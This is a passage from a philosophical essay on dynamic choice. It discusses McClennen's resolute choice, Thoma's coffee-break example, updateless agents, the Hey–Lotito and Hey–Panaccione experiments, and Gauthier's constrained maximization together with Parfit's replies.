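| Naive | Goes up meaning to gamble, then takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Goes down | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 | Normal-form coincidence |
| Resolute | Goes up and gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing | Separability |

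The naive chooser ends up with a gamble that is a dollar worse in every event than the one she turned down. The sophisticated chooser avoids this mistake, but she would have gone up and gambled if a machine could have carried out her plan. Only the resolute chooser gets the gamble she ranked highest at the start.

Dynamic consistency requires an agent's plan and her later choice to match, but it does not determine which should adjust to the other. The sophisticated chooser picks a plan that fits the choice she predicts she will make, whereas the resolute chooser sticks to the plan she adopted. McClennen argues that the sophisticated chooser is worse off for adhering to separability, because she has to settle for a plan she likes less. A defender of separability can answer that the resolute chooser is also worse off when she turns down $2,400 that she would take if offered the same choice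 afresh.

### One episode or none

This answer would be less convincing if the resolute chooser were better off than the sophisticated one by all of her rankings, including her ranking at the moment of temptation. Johanna Thoma describes such a case in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). A person can stream a television show during her coffee break. One episode would make the break interesting and still let her finish her work, but two would take too much time.

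| Time | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After the first episode | Two | One episode | None |
| After the second episode | One episode | None | Two |

If she is sophisticated, she foresees that one episode will lead to another, so she believes she can only watch none or two. At the start she prefers none to two, so she watches nothing. If she is resolute, she watches one episode and goes back to work. All three rankings place one episode above none, so the resolute chooser does better by each of them. The sophisticated chooser in effect gives up the first episode to keep herself from watching the second, which the resolute chooser can avoid without giving up anything.

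The pragmatic argument for resolute choice is that a way of choosing should serve the chooser's own preferences, and here resolve serves them better than sophistication does. But Thoma points out that the chooser can also watch two episodes, and that after the first she prefers that to stopping. Because her ranking changes halfway through the break, no way of choosing is best by all of her rankings, so her preferences don't give a single standard for judging how well she chooses.

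One might reply that the agent's preference after the first episode misrepresents what really matters to her. Thoma finds this idea attractive, but argues that it usually makes the pragmatic argument unnecessary. If what matters to the agent stays the same and favours finishing her work, stopping is the better act whether or not she resolved to stop. If what matters to her also changes after the first episode, the original difficulty returns.

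The pragmatic argument is therefore stronger in the $2,400 tree. The agent there ranks whole gambles the same way throughout, so we can use that one ranking to compare the three ways of choosing, and resolute choice ranks highest. McClennen confirms in the chapter *Connections* that his main concern was this kind of agent, whose evaluation of gambles does not fit expected-utility theory.

### Three readings of resolute choice

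It is less clear what happens in the television watcher's mind when she stops after one episode. We can understand it in three ways, which differ in how well utilities can represent her intention. Suppose that without a resolution, her utilities after the first episode would be 3 for watching two episodes, 2 for one and 1 for none.

On the changed-preference reading, her resolution alters what she wants. Watching two episodes after resolving to watch one is now worth less than 2 to her, so she stops because she prefers to. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* interprets McClennen along these lines, with the earlier self's deliberation producing a rule that guides later choices and shapes later preferences. An ordinary utility function can represent this intention if its outcomes specify whether she kept to her plan. But resolute choice is then no longer an alternative to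 sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser who knew that her resolutions had this effect would predict that she would stop after one episode, so she too would watch the first.

On the against-preference reading, her utilities remain 3, 2 and 1, and she stops anyway. Lotito describes resolute choice this way, writing that the agent deliberately makes a choice that the agent "disprefers". Nobody who maximises these utilities would stop, so modelling her requires a separate record of what she has resolved and a rule for when that resolution overrides her utilities. As with Ulysses, many decision theorists doubt that anyone can act this way. Some economists define a preference as a disposition to choose, which makes acting against one's preference impossible by definition. Thoma treats preferences as attitudes, which a person can have without acting on them.

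On the plan-first reading, she ranks whole plans. Before the break she might give "watch one and stop" a utility of 3, "watch none" 2 and "watch two" 1. After the first episode she asks only which act belongs to the plan she ranked highest. A utility function over policies can represent this ranking and yield the right acts. But by then she could rank the same plans by her new tastes, with "watch two" at the top. The utilities do not explain why the earlier ranking should govern what she does.

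McClennen's formal definitions do not fully settle which of these readings is right. He distinguishes three judgements an agent can make at a later choice: which options she accepts now, which options continue the plan she accepted at the start, and which options she would accept if the tree began there. A resolute agent accepts the options that continue her plan, and these may differ from the ones she would accept in a new tree. This suggests that she is not acting against her preferences, and that she would disprefer the same option only if she faced the choice without a history. Yet McClennen also describes the later self's preferences as contradicting those of the earlier self, which fits the against-preference reading better.

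The readings predict different behaviour. Suppose a flatmate starts the second episode without asking. The watcher will object if the resolution changed her preference, but if she was acting against her preference, she may be pleased that the flatmate has made the decision for her.

### What an agent can still affect

Bratman objects that a person can choose only among the options she controls now. Once the watcher has seen the first episode, she can only stop or continue, and she now prefers to continue. Thoma reports that, on what Bratman calls the standard view of instrumental rationality, an act is rational if it serves the preferences the agent has when she acts. If a plan no longer serves those preferences, she seems to be bound by what Thoma calls the "dead hand of the past".

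A defender of resolute choice can agree that a person can affect only the future. This limits her options, but it does not settle how she should rank them. Machina's mother cannot change the result of her coin toss, but that past result is still a good reason for her to give the treat to the child who won.

The reply works for the mother because she cares about the toss when she hands over the treat. The television watcher does not obviously care about her resolution in the same way. Unless the resolution has changed her preferences, she needs another reason to stop after one episode. One such reason is that, as she knows, as soon as a second episode ends she will wish she had stopped after one. This reason concerns only the future, so it avoids Bratman's objection. But she would have it even if she had never made a resolution, so it does not show that adopting a plan makes a difference.

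### Reasons from nothing

Bratman and the philosopher John Broome both raise the related objection that adopting a plan cannot create a reason to carry it out. If it could, a person could give herself a reason to do anything by deciding to do it. Someone who decided on a whim to watch television until dawn would then have a reason to stay up, however foolish the idea was.

One response is that adopting a plan often changes the circumstances. The watcher may have told a colleague that she will be back at four, and he may have arranged his afternoon around it. Reconsidering may also take time she needs for her work. These are real reasons to carry out the plan, and her resolution helped create them. But they would also count in a fresh calculation, so a sophisticated chooser would act on them too.

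McClennen can reply more directly. His argument supports only plans that were worth adopting, so it does not support the resolution to watch until dawn. On this view, her reason to stop after one episode comes from the merits of the plan, not from the bare fact that she adopted it. This answers the objection but makes the role of adoption harder to explain, because someone who never thought about the plan in advance would then seem to have the same reason to follow it.

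Having adopted a plan can still matter when several plans are equally good. The watcher might do equally well with an episode now and a walk later, or with a walk now and an episode later. If she switches plans halfway through, she may get two walks and no episode. She can't choose between the plans on their merits, so it helps to treat the choice as settled once she has adopted one. However, this is a reason to pick one plan and stick to it, which is weaker than a reason to follow a plan that she would now rank below another.

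### Following a plan one never adopted

Some decision theorists accept that a person can have reason to follow a plan she never adopted. An updateless agent chooses the policy that would have been best before any information arrived, and does what that policy prescribes for her actual situation. It doesn't matter whether she considered the policy beforehand.

The counterfactual mugging example shows how this differs from resolute choice. A stranger who predicts people's behaviour very reliably tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he pays a woman $10,000 only if he predicts she would have given him $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $100. She first hears about the arrangement after the coin has landed tails.

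Assuming the stranger's predictions are always right, the policy of paying on tails had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 before the toss, compared with $0 for the policy of refusing. An updateless agent therefore pays, although she knows she will get nothing in return. A resolute agent has not adopted a plan to pay, so her resoluteness gives her no reason to do so. If the stranger had explained the arrangement before the toss, she could have resolved to pay on tails, and would then have paid.

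Resolute and updateless agents both break separability, because they consider a branch of the tree that they can no longer reach. The resolute agent evaluates her policies from the moment she adopted a plan, using what she knew then. The updateless agent evaluates hers from a point before she had any information, even if she made no decision then.

Ignoring new information does not help the television watcher, because she foresaw everything that happens during her break and only her tastes change. If she evaluates policies by the tastes she has after the first episode, she will choose the policy of watching two, however little information she uses. To reach the resolute result, she would also have to keep evaluating policies by her earlier tastes.

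### Does success show that a way of choosing is rational?

Proponents of the pragmatic argument judge ways of choosing by how well they turn out for the chooser. Verbeek argues that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a way of choosing to be rational. This is familiar from gambling, where a sensible bet can lose and a foolish one can win, but Verbeek extends the point to choices over time where chance plays no part.

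Verbeek starts from an argument by David Velleman. If we select a way of choosing because it brings success, we are already using a way of choosing whose rationality we set out to establish. Verbeek does not think this settles the matter, because a pragmatist can insist that success is all one can ask of a way of choosing. But he accepts Velleman's comparison between action and belief. A person can reach a true belief carelessly or a false one despite being careful, and likewise a good result does not prove that the person decided well.

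Verbeek also doubts that we can always identify success when preferences are unstable. In his example, an agent tries to minimise her greatest possible regret. She can take B at once, or go on to a choice between A and C. The payoffs depend on which of three events occurs, and she has no idea how likely each event is. Her regret in an event is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got from the available options.

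| Option | Payoff in event 1 | Payoff in event 2 | Payoff in event 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C available | Greatest regret with only A and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

At the start she prefers A, because its greatest regret is the smallest of the three. Once she has passed up B, she prefers C, because the $10 that B would have paid in event 1 no longer counts towards her regret. A resolute agent would still take A, and on the pragmatic argument this would count as a success. But when we compare the options in pairs by the same rule, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No option is best, so getting A does not show that resolve was right.

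McClennen anticipates part of this difficulty. According to Verbeek, he claims that resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. In the television case, the two selves agree that one episode is better than none, but they disagree about whether one is better than two. Their agreement counts against the sophisticated choice, but it does not establish that stopping after one is best.

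Verbeek thinks this restriction is too strict. He holds that resolute choice can be rational even where there is no best outcome, and that naive and sophisticated choice can also be rational in the right circumstances. He still thinks success matters, because a person should not follow a procedure when she realises it leads to failure.

### Can people choose resolutely?

Another objection is that people cannot choose resolutely, even if doing so would be rational. According to Lotito, the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra model a person as a series of agents, one at each choice point. Each agent does what she prefers when her turn comes, and earlier agents have to plan around this. If a person knows what she will later prefer, Karni and Safra regard adopting a plan that conflicts with those preferences as "self-deceiving".

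Resolute choice may not need any unusual mental power. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* traces commitment and coordination to two more basic abilities, evaluation and memory. Experiments would have to show whether people use these abilities to stick to their plans. But experiments can distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers only when the choosers depart from expected-utility theory, since those who follow it all act alike.

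The economists Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran an early experiment of this kind in 1998. They gave different groups of subjects different versions of a decision problem to find out which assumption of expected-utility theory people violate. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito 2007) reports that the subjects behaved differently in the different versions. But because each group saw a different version, this comparison could not show which kind of chooser any one person was.

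To classify individuals, Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York three sets of four decision trees, with payoffs from nothing to £150. One tree in each set had the same shape as McClennen's $2,400 tree. A student who went up and then abandoned the gamble looked naive, one who went up and then gambled looked resolute, and one who went down at once looked sophisticated. The students also bid for the right to play each tree, which showed how much they thought it was worth.

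Hey and Lotito say that subjects in such experiments who face the same question twice answer differently about 25–35% of the time. They therefore classified each student by the type that best fitted all 24 observations, 12 choices and 12 bids, rather than by single choices. Most students were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

In a later experiment, Hey and Panaccione (2009, *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*) gave 71 subjects in Rome 27 two-stage problems. In each problem, a subject divided €40 between left and right. The computer then selected a side at random, and the subject divided the money on that side between two further options. A second random draw determined which of those two amounts she earned. At the end, the experimenters paid each subject her earnings from one randomly chosen problem.

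They added a fourth type, called myopic, who treats the first decision as if it were the last. The table shows what the four types would do in one problem if they had the same tastes and overweighted small probabilities. The left side has a 60% chance of selection, and the first option within it then has an 80% chance.

| Type | Amount placed on the left | Amount then placed on the first option if left comes up |
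|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |

The naive and resolute types make the same first decision because both choose what looks best at the start. Their choices differ once the naive type works out the second division again.

The resolute model fitted 39 of the 71 subjects best, the sophisticated model 16, the naive model 9 and the myopic model 7. But for 35 subjects, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Hey and Panaccione also looked separately at the 35 subjects who clearly departed from expected-utility theory. The resolute model fitted 24 of these best, the sophisticated model 7, the naive model 2 and the myopic model 2. In the published version of the study, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), the resolute model also fitted a majority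 of subjects best.

Hey and Panaccione were surprised to find so many resolute subjects. They thought their software had probably discouraged resolute choice, because it presented the problem one stage at a time and never showed the overall chances of the four final options. The earlier experiment had found slightly more naive than resolute students, so the proportions seem to depend on the task.

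These results count against the claim that nobody can behave resolutely, but they are weaker evidence about resisting temptation. A subject dividing €40 on a screen feels no pull like that of a second episode, and she makes her second decision soon after the first. The experimenters inferred her type from the amounts she chose, so they could not tell whether she had overridden a new preference or never formed one. Someone who decided on all four amounts at the start and did not recalculate when the left side came up would also be classified as resolute.

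## If a disposition is best to have, are the acts it leads to rational?

The subjects who divided euros on a screen chose alone, so nobody treated them differently for being resolute. When people deal with one another, it often matters whether others expect them to keep to their plans. A farmer may help her neighbour with his harvest only if she trusts him to help with hers later, so being trustworthy can benefit him before he has done anything for her. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that such benefits make it rational to be disposed to keep fair agreements. He also argued that it is then rational to keep them, even when breaking them would bring greater benefits.

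### Constrained maximization

Gauthier's argument concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each person's utility is 1 for defecting against a cooperator, u₂ for mutual cooperation, u₁ for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector, where 1 > u₂ > u₁ > 0.

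A straightforward maximizer always does what has the highest expected utility for him, so he defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even though defecting would give her more utility, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which disposition a person has.

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one when they meet. In all other meetings both people defect and get u₁. A constrained maximizer gains u₂ − u₁ whenever she cooperates with another, and loses u₁ whenever someone exploits her:

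EU(constrained) = u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁.

A straightforward maximizer gets more than u₁ only when he exploits someone:

EU(straightforward) = u₁ + rq(1 − u₁).

The constrained maximizer therefore does better if rp(u₂ − u₁) exceeds rq(1 − u₁) + (1 − r)qu₁. Dividing by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives the condition

p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/[r(u₂ − u₁)].

The first term on the right compares what a person gains by exploiting a cooperator with what she gains by cooperating. The second reflects the losses from meeting straightforward maximizers, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. If u₁ = 1/3 and u₂ = 2/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/r.

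| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.1 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 11 |

Suppose that p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, so that p/q is 4.5. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they can expect 0.45 from each meeting and straightforward maximizers 0.40. If only a tenth are constrained maximizers, they can expect about 0.30 and straightforward maximizers about 0.35.

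The first term on the right is always greater than 1, so p must exceed q. If people could not tell the two types apart, p could not exceed q, because a constrained maximizer would be as likely to cooperate with a defector as with someone like herself. If they could tell them apart perfectly, q would be 0, and constrained maximization would have higher expected utility however few people practised it.

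The formula leaves out the case in which one constrained maximizer trusts another who wrongly distrusts her, so that she cooperates and the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model and examines which values p and q can take. He still finds the argument defective, because it applies only to a single person entering a population whose members follow fixed rules rather than choosing rationally.

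The formula gives the best disposition for a known r, but not the r that rational people would arrive at. In the example, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, constrained maximization does better only if more than 2/7 of the population practise it. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to choose. They might all settle on constrained maximization, but they might equally all settle on straightforward maximization, and then nobody would gain by switching alone.

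### From the disposition to the act

Suppose that the condition holds. Gauthier's argument then continues as follows:

1. Constrained maximization has the highest expected utility of the dispositions a person could have.
2. It is therefore rational to acquire it.
3. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
4. It is therefore rational to cooperate with someone who one expects will cooperate, even when defecting would pay more.

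MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument similarly. Once someone has rationally acquired the disposition, it is rational for her to act morally towards people who share it. The formula supports only the first step, acquiring the disposition. *Morals by Agreement* does not explain how someone could take the second, and *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) attributes this gap to Gauthier's concern with what people should do.

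Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the third step. He accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that serves one's interests, but argues that acting on it may still be irrational. In one example, which he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill him and the children to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can now see that threats will not work on the man and that the man cannot call the police, so the robber is likely to leave.

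It was rational to take the drug. But while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that such acts are useful, since they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then changes the example so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, yet it still results from the best disposition the man could have at that moment. The third step therefore implies that burning them is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

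This is a convincing counterexample to the third step as it stands. It is less damaging to constrained maximization, because a constrained maximizer understands what she is doing and can explain how the disposition benefits her. Gauthier could restrict the third step to dispositions that work through a person's own reasoning. He would then have to explain why such reasoning makes an act rational, because the benefit of having the disposition would no longer be enough to show that it does.

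Parfit also asks when the disposition has to be beneficial. In another example, two men live on a desert island, and one has a bomb. He repeatedly threatens to set it off, hoping to enslave the other. The other man protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and the bomb's owner can see this. Then, in a momentary lapse, the owner threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

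| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Should the man ignore the threat? | Should someone keep a promise he could secretly break? |
|---|---|---|
| When he acquired it, he had good reason to expect it to improve his life | Yes, although it will kill him | Yes |
| He still has reason to believe that acquiring it improved his life | Yes, if it saved his life earlier | Yes, if being trustworthy has paid overall |
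| He has reason to believe that having it now is improving his life | No | No |

Gauthier first accepted the rule in the top row, then switched to the one below it. Parfit replies with a version of the case in which learning to ignore threats saved the man's life long ago, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. If he hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. It seems absurd that he should die because the disposition once saved him.

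The rule in the bottom row avoids this result, but it does not support keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps a person while he is negotiating an agreement. When the time comes to keep his word, he would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break his promise, unless he is negotiating another agreement at that time.

### Can a useful theory be false?

Gauthier also defended the third step by comparing theories of rationality. On the standard theory, an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. People who accept this theory may miss out on agreements that would benefit them, so Gauthier argued that the theory itself gives them a reason to replace it with his.

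Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's use of the standard theory to support his own. The two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendations don't matter. Gauthier later dropped the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that people do better if they accept his theory. But a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and conceded that these beliefs could still be false. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties act rationally.

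On nuclear deterrence, the philosopher David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy succeeds because of the intention or disposition, and that the acts that are bad for the agent are unwelcome side effects. In the same way, a farmer gets his neighbour's help because she believes he will return it, and any help he gives in return comes after he has benefited.

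### What can a person sincerely promise?

Gauthier relied less on dispositions in his later work. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from a single exchange between two farmers, a man whose crops will be ready next week and a woman whose crops will be ready a week later. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation does not matter to him, and he is indifferent to her welfare. Suppose each gains 5 from receiving help and loses 2 by giving it.

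If they help each other, he gets 5 − 2 = 3. If neither helps, he gets 0. If she helps and he breaks his word, he gets 5. On the standard theory, he should break his word. Both of them know this, so she refuses to help and he gets 0.

He would do better if he could assure her that he will return her help. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so the assurance has to be sincere. But he cannot sincerely assure her that he will do something if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do it when the time comes. He might give his word sincerely and later break it, but he cannot choose that course in advance, because choosing it would make the assurance insincere. The best course he can choose is to give his word and keep it, which is worth 3. Gauthier concludes that, once she has helped him, he has sufficient reason to help her.

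Someone who agrees with Parfit can accept almost all of this and say that the farmer would benefit from believing that it is rational to return the help, even though this belief would be false. Gauthier admits that this position is formally consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when another account would not. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by everything it brings about, including the agreements it makes possible, and calling an act rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it.

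The proposal depends on a difference between action and belief. A false belief might improve someone's life, but we do not call it rational for that reason, because beliefs aim at truth. Gauthier denies that individual acts have a corresponding standard. Verbeek objects that Gauthier makes the wrong comparison by asking how well someone's life goes in both cases. For belief, the counterpart of a life going well is having many true beliefs. A person may end up with more true beliefs by ignoring good evidence on some occasion, but she cannot recognise this while forming the belief. Gauthier says much the same about action, so Verbeek does not see the kind of difference Gauthier needs.

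The farmers' case still improves on the argument from dispositions, because the farmer takes no drug, does not deceive himself, and returns the help for a reason he can state. But he needs that reason only because he cannot lie well. A farmer who could convincingly fake sincerity would get 5, and Gauthier sets such cases aside.

### Gauthier's later test

Having given one's word is not always a sufficient reason to keep it, since some promises are foolish. Gauthier imagines someone who promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Missing the meeting would barely inconvenience the acquaintance, so it is rational to break the promise.

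Keeping only the best promises one could have made would go too far in the other direction. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. If the buyer paid only when his offer turned out to be the lowest the owner would have accepted, sellers would have no reason to trust him. As long as the object is worth at least $100 to him, he is no worse off for having made the offer, and Gauthier thinks he should pay.

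These examples lead to a test that a person applies when the time comes to act. She compares how well her life will go if she keeps her commitment with how well it would have gone if she had never made it. If keeping it leaves her at least as well off, keeping it is rational, even if breaking it would be better still. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best now.

The test applies only where an earlier act required the intention. A person can buy a plane ticket without intending to use it, so staying home does not conflict with buying it. But nobody can sincerely promise help while intending to withhold it.

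Threats fare differently. Gauthier describes two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing, because he expects the other to maintain it alone. She threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, but he stops anyway. If she had made no threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, an outcome we can value at 0 for her. Suppose carrying out the threat would leave her 4 worse off.

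| Commitment | Result of keeping it | Result of never having made it | Result of breaking it | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to return help | 3 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Failed threat | −4 | 0 | 0 | No |

Someone who faces the cost of keeping a promise has usually already gained from making it, because the other person has done her part. A threat, however, has to be carried out only if the other person doesn't give in, so someone deciding whether to carry it out knows that it has failed. By the same test, Gauthier would drink the poison in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where a billionaire pays a person for intending to drink it, whether or not she later does.

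Gauthier earlier held that if it was rational to make a threat, it was rational to carry it out, and he used this view to defend nuclear deterrence. He later rejected this view because, when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it did not improve her life, and she would be ignoring this if she carried it out anyway.

### When luck turns against the plan

The test also rules out some promises worth making. In another of Gauthier's examples, mutual help will be worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so he would like to promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, so he cannot sincerely make an unconditional promise to help.

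If he promised to help only when lucky, helping him would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to his neighbour, and she can get 9 by refusing. So they both harvest alone, although an unconditional promise would have given both better prospects.

Mutual insurance has the same structure. Suppose two farmers agree that if either one's barn burns down, the other will help rebuild it. Both may be safer with the agreement than without it. But if only one barn burns, the farmer who has to help would have been better off without the agreement. Gauthier's test therefore allows him to withdraw when his neighbour needs the help.

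Gauthier's remedy is to treat individual commitments as parts of a larger one. He calls these larger commitments policies, but they are general intentions, such as a firm's intention to retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. Carrying out a failed threat is then rational if the person is still better off than if she had never adopted the general intention. Suppose she gains 2 from each successful threat and loses 4 by carrying out a failed one. After five successes and one failure, she is 10 − 4 = 6 ahead if she carries out the failed threat, so doing so is rational. If she would lose 100 by carrying it out, doing so is not rational, however unlikely failure seemed when she made the threat. Gauthier concludes that a rational person cannot sincerely make such "apocalyptic" threats.

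This extension raises the difficulty with the coconut again. After five successes, she still loses 4 by retaliating, and retaliation may do her no further good if nobody will learn of it. Her earlier gains leave her ahead overall, but she would keep them whether or not she retaliated. The farmer can at least say that he is returning help to the person who gave it, whereas she owes nothing to the neighbour who defied her.

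Gauthier accepts that his account cannot ensure the best life from every point of view. An apocalyptic threat may be someone's best chance of avoiding disaster, but a rational person will be unable to make it. If she could, she might later have to knowingly bring disaster on herself.

### Gauthier and McClennen on resolute choice

In 1997 Gauthier published a critique and defence of resolute choice. Verbeek groups it with *Morals by Agreement* and *Assure and Threaten* as work in which Gauthier, like McClennen, judges ways of choosing by their success. Gauthier and McClennen both reject the idea that a rational agent considers only the future.

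Gauthier and McClennen describe the agent who keeps to a plan differently. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009) summarises Gauthier's thesis as a claim about being *disposed* to choose according to a fair cooperative scheme. Verbeek's *Reasons and Intentions* (2008) reports that McClennen finds the word "disposition" misleading. A resolute agent acts on her earlier decision without first having to become a different kind of person. By 1994 Gauthier had moved closer to this view, since the farmer acts on a particular assurance he gave.

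McClennen's case for resolute choice depends on the earlier and later selves agreeing about the plan. One reason they might agree, according to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, is that planning saves scarce resources that the agent values at both times. Gauthier states more precisely what the later self has to accept. Once the farmer has received help, he would rather break his word than keep it, so he no longer ranks the plan highest. But he still prefers having made and kept the agreement to having made none, and Gauthier requires only this of the later self.

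The same test would support the television watcher who stops after one episode. Without a resolution she would have watched nothing, and she always prefers one episode to that. Applying the test to her extends Gauthier's argument, because he sets aside cases in which a person's values change.

Gauthier's test conflicts with McClennen's view in the $2,400 tree, where the resolute chooser goes up and plans to gamble. Suppose she is lucky and reaches the choice between the gamble and the sure $2,400. If she had made no plan, she would have gone down at the start, and the same luck would have brought her $2,401. She prefers that to the gamble, so keeping to her plan leaves her worse off, by her own ranking, than if she had never made it. Under the test, she should therefore take the $2,400. Since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely plan to gamble.

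McClennen's chooser gets the prospects she ranked highest at the start, but she may have to keep to her plan after learning that she would have been better off without it. Gauthier's test avoids this only by ruling out some plans that offered her the best prospects. McClennen's approach is more useful to farmers who want to insure each other's barns, though Gauthier's is easier to defend to the farmer who ends up paying.

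Gauthier later weakened his claim about morality too. According to Verbeek, Gauthier came to accept that someone with no place for morality in their life has no reason to be moral, just as someone with no place for friendship has no reason to act as a friend. He still held that people who intend to cooperate conditionally have a genuine reason to do so.

### Is a disposition a policy, a preference or an intention?

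Constrained maximization resembles a policy because it specifies what an agent should do with every kind of partner. A constrained maximizer benefits because other people detect her disposition and respond to it before she acts, whereas a policy in an ordinary decision tree affects the results only through the acts it prescribes. To represent this benefit, the tree must let a partner's choice depend on the agent's policy or on evidence of it. Otherwise, keeping one's word would differ from breaking it only in the burden of returning the help, and breaking it would always look better.

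One could instead treat the disposition as a preference. If the farmer valued keeping his word at 3, returning the help would be worth 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 to him, compared with 5 for breaking his word, so the standard theory would recommend returning it. Verbeek notes that Gauthier did not mean this. Becoming a constrained maximizer does not change a person's preferences in this way or remove her later options. If a storm destroyed the neighbour's crops before the farmer's turn came, a farmer who wanted to return the help might be sorry to lose the chance, whereas Gauthier's farmer, who does not care about his neighbour, would be glad not to have to help.

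The farmer's assurance expresses an intention, because he has settled on helping her if she helps him. His general disposition to return favours need not be an intention. He may have returned favours since childhood without ever deciding to, in which case the disposition explains why he forms such intentions. The man who took the drug is disposed to behave wildly, but he has not settled on burning his manuscripts as part of a plan.

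The philosopher Claire Finkelstein, whose argument Verbeek summarises, objects to explaining plans by dispositions or habits because a disposition that carries out a plan more or less automatically produces the act without showing that it is rational. She proposes that people deliberate about packages, each consisting of an intention and the act that fulfils it. The farmer can either promise to return the help and then do so, which is worth 3 to him, or do neither, which is worth 0. He evaluates the package as a whole, so returning the help can be rational as part of it, even though that act leaves him 2 worse off.

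Verbeek also describes a judge who intends to apply the law in every case. The Missionaries of Charity, an order of nuns, wanted to turn two burnt-out buildings in Manhattan into a homeless shelter. Officials refused a permit because the plans had no lift, although the order's rule forbade the nuns to use one. The nuns did not appeal, but if they had, a judge committed to applying the law would probably have ruled against them.

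If people trust the law because they look at past rulings, the judge can include in her expected-utility calculation both the damage that an exception would do to that trust and the good that the shelter would do. If people instead rely on her firm commitment to apply the law, the benefit comes from her having made that commitment before any case arrives. She then faces the farmer's problem, because by the time she has to rule against the nuns, her commitment has already produced the trust.

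## Can an intention be written as a preference over policies?

An intention should be easiest to represent as a preference when nobody else responds to it, because it then matters only through what the agent does. Suppose a woman who lives alone decides on Monday to repaint her spare room on Saturday. She has told nobody she will do it, and she could take a day trip instead. We might represent her decision as a preference for policies in which she paints over those in which she doesn't, as a value she places on keeping her plan, or as a filter that removes the trip before she compares her options.

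### A plan for Saturday

On Monday she foresees three kinds of Saturday morning.

| Saturday morning | Chance | Utility of painting | Utility of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 10 | 8 |
| Unusually fine weather | 0.15 | 10 | 11 |
| A leak has soaked the wall | 0.05 | −10 | 8 |

A leak would make her reconsider, but fine weather would not, because she regards Saturday as settled. So she will paint on an ordinary or fine morning, and take the trip if the wall is soaked. She has not thought of a fourth possibility, that a neighbour needs a lift to hospital. If that happened, she would value helping at 100 and painting at 10, so she should drop the plan.

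A policy gives an act for each of the three foreseen mornings, so there are eight policies. These are the ones that matter here:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Paint only on an ordinary morning | 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 11 + 0.05 × 8 = 10.05 |
| Paint unless there is a leak | 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.90 |
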